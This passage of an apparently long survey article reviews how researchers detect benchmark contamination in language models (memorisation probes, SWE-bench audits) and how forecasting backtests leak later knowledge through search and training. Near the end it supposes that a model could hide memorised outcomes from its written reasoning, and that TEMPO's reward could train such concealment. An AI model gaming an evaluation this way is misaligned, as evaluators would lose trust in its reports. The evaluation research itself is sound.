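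Even with prefill, about 93% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 were in the assistant's own voice when the added context was left out, and the models gave the correct next token at only about 1% of positions. Opus 4.5 scored a perfect 1.00 on the 500-problem version of MATH, but this came from three changed predictions in a single document. Lau and colleagues do not treat the Claude scores as evidence of contamination.

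The other three models continued the text more often, but the scores were hard to interpret. The 2026 texts in the last two rows were the controls.

| Text | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pages from the Pile | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| GSM8K | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| MMLU | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| AIME 2026 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Reddit posts from 2026 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

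All three models almost certainly trained on Wikipedia, but it scored close to new Reddit posts. MMLU, which is widely available online, scored lower than the Reddit posts on every model. Lau and colleagues think strong models predict familiar text so well without context that few predictions change. The controls are also uncertain, because the developers of Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have not published cutoffs and the models may have seen some of the 2026 text. Some providers have since withdrawn prefill from newer models, which makes the method harder to use on them.

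### Recognising software projects

For software benchmarks, a tester can combine a probe with public records of when code changed. Wu and colleagues audited leaderboard submissions with a tool called BenchChecker, which first tests whether a model can reproduce code from a project. It finds passages that recur in the project's code and contain a word rarely found elsewhere. It then gives the model the code leading up to that word and counts how often the model supplies it. If a model normally predicts 10% of such words correctly in unfamiliar projects, it has about a 0.3% chance of getting at least 12 out of 50 right in a project that is also unfamiliar.

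This probe also depends on dates, because the normal guessing rate for each commercial model comes from projects newer than its cutoff. New projects may use libraries and names that were absent from the model's training data, which would make the guessing rate too low and old projects look more familiar than they should. But new projects often copy old code, which raises the rate. In tests on open models, copying caused about 90% of the false alarms at this stage.

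Every commercial model appeared to contain information about every project in the two benchmarks, which is plausible for popular software such as Django. The probe therefore did not separate contaminated tasks from clean ones. Only the second stage separated them, by checking whether the fix was still in the project's code at the cutoff, without querying the model.

Wu and colleagues report lower success rates on SWE-bench Verified after removing the tasks counted as contaminated. As with LiveMedBench, they compare the remaining tasks with the full benchmark, which understates the difference between the removed and remaining tasks. The table compares these two groups directly, using the paper's counts for the best submission with each model. The last column holds the mix of difficulty constant, using the benchmark's estimates of how long each fix would take a person.

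| Model | Counted as contaminated | Counted as clean | Gap in points | Gap at equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25.8% | 12.9% | 12.9 | 9.9 |
| Claude 3.5 | 67.1% | 51.8% | 15.4 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 64.4% | 10.5 | 6.1 |
| Doubao-Seed | 81.0% | 74.7% | 6.3 | 2.5 |

The clean group contains more of the hard tasks, which explains part of every gap. Each unadjusted gap has a margin of error of about 7 to 10 points, so Doubao-Seed's could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues report that success rates for the top ten submissions fell by at least 20% of their original value on tasks that would take a person one to four hours. But the benchmark has only 42 such tasks, and all ten submissions attempted the same ones.

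The gaps for the older models are more convincing, but the clean tasks may be harder in ways the time estimates don't reflect. For example, a fix that later developers removed or rewrote may have involved more complicated code. Wu and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps in newer models to better generalisation, but the gaps could also be smaller because newer models are good enough to solve the harder tasks.

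In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang and colleagues tested models' knowledge of a project's files. They gave models only the text of a bug report, without the code or a list of files, and asked which file contained the bug. The highest accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on projects outside the benchmark.

A bug report often mentions a function or an error message that points to the right file, so a model can score well without relying on memory. The 23-point difference suggests models know the benchmark's projects unusually well, but they could have learned the layout of those projects from ordinary code and documentation without seeing the test items. Bug reports in some projects may also give clearer clues.

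Having seen a fix does not guarantee success either. Wu and colleagues studied 30 tasks that the top ten submissions consistently failed, even though the fix was probably in the training data. In 16 of them, the model looked for the bug in the wrong place.

### Whether post-training hides the signal

Most of these methods look for traces of pre-training, but the models people use have also been post-trained. In Lau and colleagues' tests, ordinary post-training barely weakened the "tells" signal. The AUC stayed the same or rose for four of the five models they checked, and fell from 0.910 to 0.859 for OLMo 7B. The post-training used example replies and, for some models, people's preferences between pairs of replies. None of the five was a reasoning model, trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

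*On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a short period of reinforcement learning hid much of the evidence that models had been fine-tuned on benchmark items. The usual detectors could find the contamination before that step. When the researchers instead fine-tuned an existing reasoning model on benchmark questions with worked solutions as the last training step, most detectors did little better than guessing. The model had become more confident on similar questions it had not seen too, so the seen ones no longer stood out.

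The two studies are compatible because Lau and colleagues tested for whole collections of pre-training text, while the other study tested for benchmark items added later. The second case is closer to what concerns leaderboard readers. Chat formatting can also make a probe fail when the model still remembers the item. A score may therefore remain inflated after the usual traces have disappeared, and the experiments described earlier showed that post-training can increase the advantage from contamination.

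### What a positive or negative result justifies

What a positive result shows depends on the probe. If a model reproduces a long, distinctive test item without web access, a copy of that item was almost certainly in its training data. A significant result on the ordering test is strong evidence that the model was trained on the benchmark's file, provided the order was arbitrary. High scores from CoDeC or "tells" show that the model is familiar with that kind of text, but not whether it was trained on the test items themselves.

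None of these results measures how many points contamination added, because a model may recognise a question but not remember the answer, or may have been able to answer it anyway. Measuring the inflation still requires comparing scores, such as those on items from before and after the training cutoff, with a clean control.

How much a negative result means depends on how often the probe detects contamination in that particular model. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model saw a benchmark, and the probe gives 5% false alarms. If it detects 90% of real cases, as "tells" did on the open models, a negative result lowers the chance of contamination to

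0.5 × 0.10/(0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 10%.

If the probe detects only 20% of contamination cases in a commercial model, the same negative result lowers the chance of contamination only to 46%. The tester should therefore also run the probe on text that the model has almost certainly seen. The method's low scores for MMLU on Kimi and DeepSeek are not good evidence that these models haven't seen MMLU, because the method could not clearly recognise Wikipedia either.

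The most useful check on a positive result is to run the same probe on unseen items of the same age and type. Haimes and colleagues want benchmark creators to keep some items private, and these would work if they were chosen at random. If the probe gives a stronger signal on the public items than on the private ones, neither date nor style can easily explain the difference.

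## Testing forecasts of events that have already happened

In a backtest, a model forecasts past events as if from an earlier date. Dates matter more here than in other tests because a forecasting question becomes a factual one once the event has happened. A new mathematics problem still takes reasoning a year later, unless the model has seen it or something close to it. But a model can answer a question about who will win an election without forecasting if its training data includes the result, and news reports will contain the result even if nobody published the question. Keeping the questions private or rewording them therefore does little to prevent leakage.

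### Live tests and backtests

The alternative that avoids contamination is to ask about events that haven't happened yet, record the forecasts and wait for the outcomes. ForecastBench works this way. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026), it issues a new set of questions every two weeks, some drawn from sources such as Wikipedia and Yahoo Finance.

The main drawback of live testing is that it is slow. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call it the gold standard but note that it can take months or years. Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026), in *WORLDREASONER*, write that live tests are also hard to repeat, because the information a model can search changes between runs.

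A backtest gives results immediately, but an uncontaminated one can use only events from after the model's training data ended, and stated cutoffs are an unreliable guide to that date. For the newest models, this leaves a short period, which limits both the number of questions and how far ahead the model can be tested. Success at short-range forecasts may not carry over to long-range ones. Paleka and colleagues found that cutoffs were moving closer to release dates, which shortens the usable period further.

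### Questions that reveal their own answers

Choosing only questions that have already been settled can give away the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A tester in 2025 can include this question because her death has settled it. But a model that has access to the test date can infer that the answer is "no", because a "yes" could not be settled until 2026.

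Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another had this flaw. If a model would otherwise average a Brier score of 0.20 on these questions but can deduce every answer, its overall score improves by about 0.008 when they make up 3.8% of the dataset and 0.02 when they make up 10%. The larger figure is close to the 0.024 that the deliberately contaminated Qwen3.5 model gained from training on outcomes. Testers can avoid the problem by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been settled by the time of the test.

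Questions written from news reports have a related problem, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One question in Dai and colleagues' dataset is whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would think to ask this before the event.

To measure such clues, Paleka and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on some of the dataset's questions and tested it on later ones without giving it any articles. It got up to 80% of the four-option questions right, against 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, it got only 55% and 59% right, against 50% for guessing. The 80% score is far too high for a model with no information about the period, though some of its success could come from legitimate patterns in how often certain kinds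 of event happen.

### Searches that return later knowledge

Forecasting systems often search the web, so a backtest has to hide everything published after the date the forecast is supposed to be made. Search engines' date filters don't do this reliably, because site owners update old pages without changing the date, and sidebars show current headlines. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October.

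Search rankings can leak later information even when the pages themselves are old. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about US politics, although few people associated the date with politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. The ranking presumably reflected data from after the attack. This kind of leak is harder to prove than a misdated page, and a filter that checks each page's content would not catch it.

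*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) measured this leakage on nearly 400 resolved questions. With Google's date filter on, searches returned at least one page containing major later information for 71% of the questions, and a page that directly revealed the answer for 41%. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. A model's Brier score was 0.24 with pages without leaks, barely better than always answering 50%, and 0.10 with pages that leaked strongly.

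A second language model can screen the search results before the forecaster reads them. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models on the same 300 questions. GLM-5 scored 45 out of 100 without search, 72 with date-limited search and 56 when screening was added. Screening lowered the four models' scores by 13 to 16 points. Some of that drop may come from losing legitimate evidence, because the screen kept only about 42% of the results and also removed harmless material such as schedules of future events.

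In a separate audit of 10,000 screened results, Ma and colleagues found that 1.37% still contained later facts. That rate is low, but each question could have up to 20 results before screening. If eight remained after screening and the leaks were spread evenly, about one attempt in ten would include a leaked fact.

A fixed archive of pages saved at the time excludes later edits. Chi and colleagues use a fixed collection of 14,141 articles and hide any dated after the simulated forecast date. But their system gathered some of its evidence after the outcomes were known, so its selection of older articles may still favour topics that later proved important.

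### Human forecasts to copy

Many test questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as the bettors' combined forecast. A model that finds the price can copy it. Paleka and colleagues cite a Manifold question about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023.

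Live tests are also vulnerable to copying, because a system that looks up the current market price can match the human crowd without forecasting anything itself. Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring how much a model improves on the crowd, which would allow the tester to give the model the price.

### What old questions do to a comparison of models

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, a July 2026 study, found higher accuracy on older questions and a different ranking of models on clean ones. However, only 48 of its 94 clean questions came from the original 208, so the change of questions could also have altered the ranking.

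Some of the cutoffs are also doubtful. The study uses September 2024 for GPT-5.4, while Chi and colleagues use August 2025. If the later date is right, 129 of the 181 questions that the study counts as resolving after the cutoff actually resolved before it. By the earlier formula for a wrong date, exposure would then have to add about 75 points to produce the measured 22-point gap. That is implausible, so most of the gap would need another explanation, such as the small sample of 27 older questions.

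The study also compares ten models that run on companies' servers with five small ones that run locally. When it averaged the forecasts within each group, the small models' Brier score was 35.8% worse than the larger models' on the full set but only 8.9% worse on the clean one. The small models' score hardly changed, from 0.345 to 0.340, while the larger models' worsened from 0.254 to 0.312. This is weak evidence that the larger models had memorised outcomes. Four of the five small models have cutoffs earlier than all the questions, which should make them a clean control, but the small models did much worse than the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%, so their scores are a poor guide to whether the newer questions were harder.

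### Filtering each model's questions

One remedy is to choose the test questions separately for each model. Chi and colleagues start with the same 120 questions for every model, then exclude those whose estimated start date is earlier than that model's cutoff. The table shows accuracy without search. The last column can be calculated from the other results.

| Model | Cutoff used | All 120 questions | Questions kept | Questions removed |
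|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 53.3% | 53.4% of 118 | 50.0% of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | 67.5% | 66.7% of 108 | 75.0% of 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2025 | 65.0% | 54.4% of 68 | 78.8% of 52 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 69.2% | 52.7% of 55 | 83.1% of 65 |

Without the filter, GPT-5.4 seems far better than GPT-4o. With it, their scores are almost the same, although they now come from different questions.

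Chi and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4's fall to memorisation, which probably explains only part of it. The filter removes questions by the date they opened, but most of the benchmark's questions resolved between December 2025 and February 2026, after GPT-5.4's cutoff, so the model could not have memorised their outcomes. It may have done well on some of the removed questions because it had legitimate early information about them, or because they were easier.

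The filter also requires a known cutoff. Qwen3.5 397B has none, so Chi and colleagues report its unfiltered score of 66.7% only for reference.

### Outcomes that straddle the cutoff

A model's training cutoff can fall in the middle of the period a forecast covers. If the training data ends in March 2025, a forecast of a company's share price over the whole of 2025 may be partly contaminated, because the data could include what happened in the first three months.

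Fu, Zhang and colleagues faced this problem in *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (October 2026), a study of US healthcare shares. They had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4-mini rate daily summaries of company news, then measured the rank correlation between the ratings and later returns. For comparison, they used GPT-2, whose original training data ends in 2017, after fine-tuning it on records from before 2020.

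The study counted a forecast as newer than a model's training cutoff if the outcome period ended after that date, even if it began earlier. For twelve-month returns, this gave 15 monthly sets of newer forecasts for Claude Sonnet 4, but only two had outcome periods entirely after its cutoff. GPT-5.4-mini had ten sets, none with outcome periods entirely after its cutoff. Most of the newer forecasts could therefore still benefit from leaked information, which would make leakage harder to detect.

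At twelve months, Claude Sonnet 4's advantage over GPT-2 fell from 0.020 before its cutoff to −0.002 after it, and GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 0.042 to 0.011. Neither drop was statistically significant, though leakage would produce the same pattern. A placebo comparison of GPT-2 with FinBERT, another older model, showed a larger change of 0.070 at Claude's cutoff, although neither model's training data could have included the outcomes. Fu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about leakage at twelve months. At one and three months, the newer models' advantage over GPT-2 was never more than 0.004 before the cutoffs and did not shrink afterwards.

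A clean test of twelve-month forecasts can't be scored until a year after the model's training cutoff. For a model whose data ends in June 2026, the first results would come in mid-2027.

### Telling a model to forget, and hiding the names

The easiest way to reuse old questions is to tell the model to ignore information from after a certain date. Ma and colleagues cite two studies, including *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, that found such instructions unreliable.

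Removing names and dates makes it harder for the model to recognise the event. Fu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini financial data and news summaries for 300 companies, once with names and dates and once without, and told it both times not to use outside knowledge. Before the cutoff, including names and dates raised the correlation with twelve-month returns by 0.025, about a fifth of the 0.134 achieved without them. After the cutoff, it raised the correlation by only 0.008. For three-month returns, the gain fell from 0.013 to 0.001.

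A company's name can legitimately help a model forecast, so the drop in the gain after the cutoff is better evidence of leakage than the gain itself. The drop was statistically significant at three months but not at twelve. Hiding names does not fully prevent leakage, because a model may still recognise a company from its finances or from the events in the summary.

### Checking each claim in the reasoning

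TimeSPEC, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, checks the reasons a model gives for its forecast:

1. The model searches for evidence with a date filter and drafts a forecast with its reasoning.
2. A supervising step splits the reasoning into separate claims and finds out when each became public.
3. If any claim is too recent, the system discards it, searches again and checks the new reasoning.
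4. A final step makes the forecast from the question and the approved claims alone.

They measure leakage by weighting each claim by its influence, the average change in the forecast when that claim is added to different combinations of the others. If φᵢ is a claim's influence and ℓᵢ is 1 for a claim that became public too late and 0 otherwise,

leakage = Σ |φᵢ|ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|.

If one leaked claim has an influence of 0.3 and two legitimate claims have 0.1 each, leakage is 0.3/0.5 = 60%.

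The table shows the results for 1,942 questions that resolved before all three models' cutoffs. Each cell gives the leakage, then the Brier score.

| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 5.2%, 0.195 | 2.7%, 0.132 | 1.0%, 0.161 |
| Instruction and self-review | 1.6%, 0.201 | 1.7%, 0.132 | 0.8%, 0.160 |
| Date-limited search | 13.1%, 0.146 | 8.9%, 0.122 | 4.7%, 0.158 |
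| TimeSPEC | 1.8%, 0.161 | 1.0%, 0.126 | 0.8%, 0.161 |

TimeSPEC removes most of the leakage that search introduces. On 827 questions from after the cutoffs, whose answers the models could not have memorized, date-limited search still produced 17–19% leakage, and TimeSPEC reduced this to 3–4%.

It is much less clear that TimeSPEC stops a model from using its memory. The leakage measure covers only the claims a model writes down, and a model that remembers an outcome can leave it out of its written reasoning and still give the event a 90% chance. Kimi K2.5's self-review cut its measured leakage by more than a third without changing its Brier score. The language model that makes TimeSPEC's final forecast still has everything it learned in training, although Zhang and colleagues say that unchecked knowledge cannot influence that forecast.

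Zhang and colleagues' test on shares has the same difficulty. Qwen3.5-35B had to rank companies by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020 using only what people knew before the pandemic. It scored 0.704 with an instruction and 0.613 with TimeSPEC, where guessing averages 0.5. They treat the lower score as what an honest analyst could have achieved at the time. But measured leakage was still 12.2%, and the test doesn't establish how an analyst without hindsight would have scored.

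### Training a model to respect a date

*TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model not to use evidence from after a cutoff date. The model writes several answers to each question and lists its evidence with dates. If any answer in the group contains a leaked claim, meaning one based on evidence from after the cutoff, each answer gets a reward of exp(−0.5n), where n is its number of leaked claims. An answer with none gets 1, and an answer with one gets 0.61. The model is rewarded for accurate forecasts only when no answer in the group contains a leaked claim.

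The table gives leakage and then the score for Qwen3.5-35B, and a higher score is better. Leakage in this table is the plain share of claims that are too recent, so the figures can't be compared with those in the previous table. The control is the original model, given only an instruction and tested on questions from after its cutoff.

| Method | Share returns | Athletes' salaries | Court cases |
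|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 12.7%, 0.690 | 11.9%, 0.558 | 2.1%, 0.675 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.5%, 0.590 | 0.7%, 0.656 | 0.8%, 0.811 |
| TEMPO | 2.4%, 0.630 | 1.7%, 0.631 | 0.6%, 0.741 |
| Control | 0.2%, 0.497 | 0.4%, 0.549 | 0.0%, 0.647 |

Across two models and three tasks, TEMPO reduced leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. TimeSPEC leaked less than TEMPO in five of the six comparisons, but it needs searches and repeated checks for every question, while a TEMPO model answers in one pass.

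Zhang and Stadie take TEMPO's higher scores than the control as evidence of genuine forecasting. But the training could also teach the model to use its memory without mentioning it, because it penalises leaked claims only when the model states them and then rewards accuracy on events whose outcomes the model may know. The control doesn't rule this out, since it tests the original model on different questions. Running the TEMPO model on questions from after its cutoff would be a better test.

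The court-case result is also weaker than it looks. TEMPO scored 0.741, measured as one minus the Brier score, which is slightly below the 0.75 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. The method requires access to a model's weights, so it can't be used on most leading commercial models.

### Models trained only on older text

The surest way to rule out later knowledge is to use models trained only on text from before the event, such as *DatedGPT* or those of He and colleagues. However, these models are much weaker than the leading ones.

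How much the weakness matters depends on the task. GPT-2 has only 124 million parameters, but Fu and colleagues found it nearly as good as Claude Sonnet 4 at rating news summaries. Before Claude's cutoff, GPT-2's ratings had a correlation of 0.016 with one-month returns, and Claude's had 0.020. Fu and colleagues also used language models to turn company news into numbers for ranking shares. After adjusting for price and trading volume, GPT-2's ranking had a correlation of 0.039 with twelve-month returns, and a 2025 model's had 0.034.

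Open-ended forecasting needs more knowledge and reasoning. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Llama 3.1 8B had a December 2023 cutoff, so its training data could not have included any of the outcomes, but its Brier score was 0.394. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a better score of 0.273, though memorized outcomes may have helped. An older model also lacks information that a forecaster could legitimately use, such as knowledge of 2024 when making forecasts in 2025.

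The clean model's input must also be free of information from after the forecast date. GPT-5.4-mini, whose training data runs to August 2025, wrote the news summaries that GPT-2 rated. It could have emphasised details that later proved important, which would have given GPT-2 information about later events. Fu and colleagues therefore also had GPT-2 rate the original news records, and they treat only those ratings as clean at every step.
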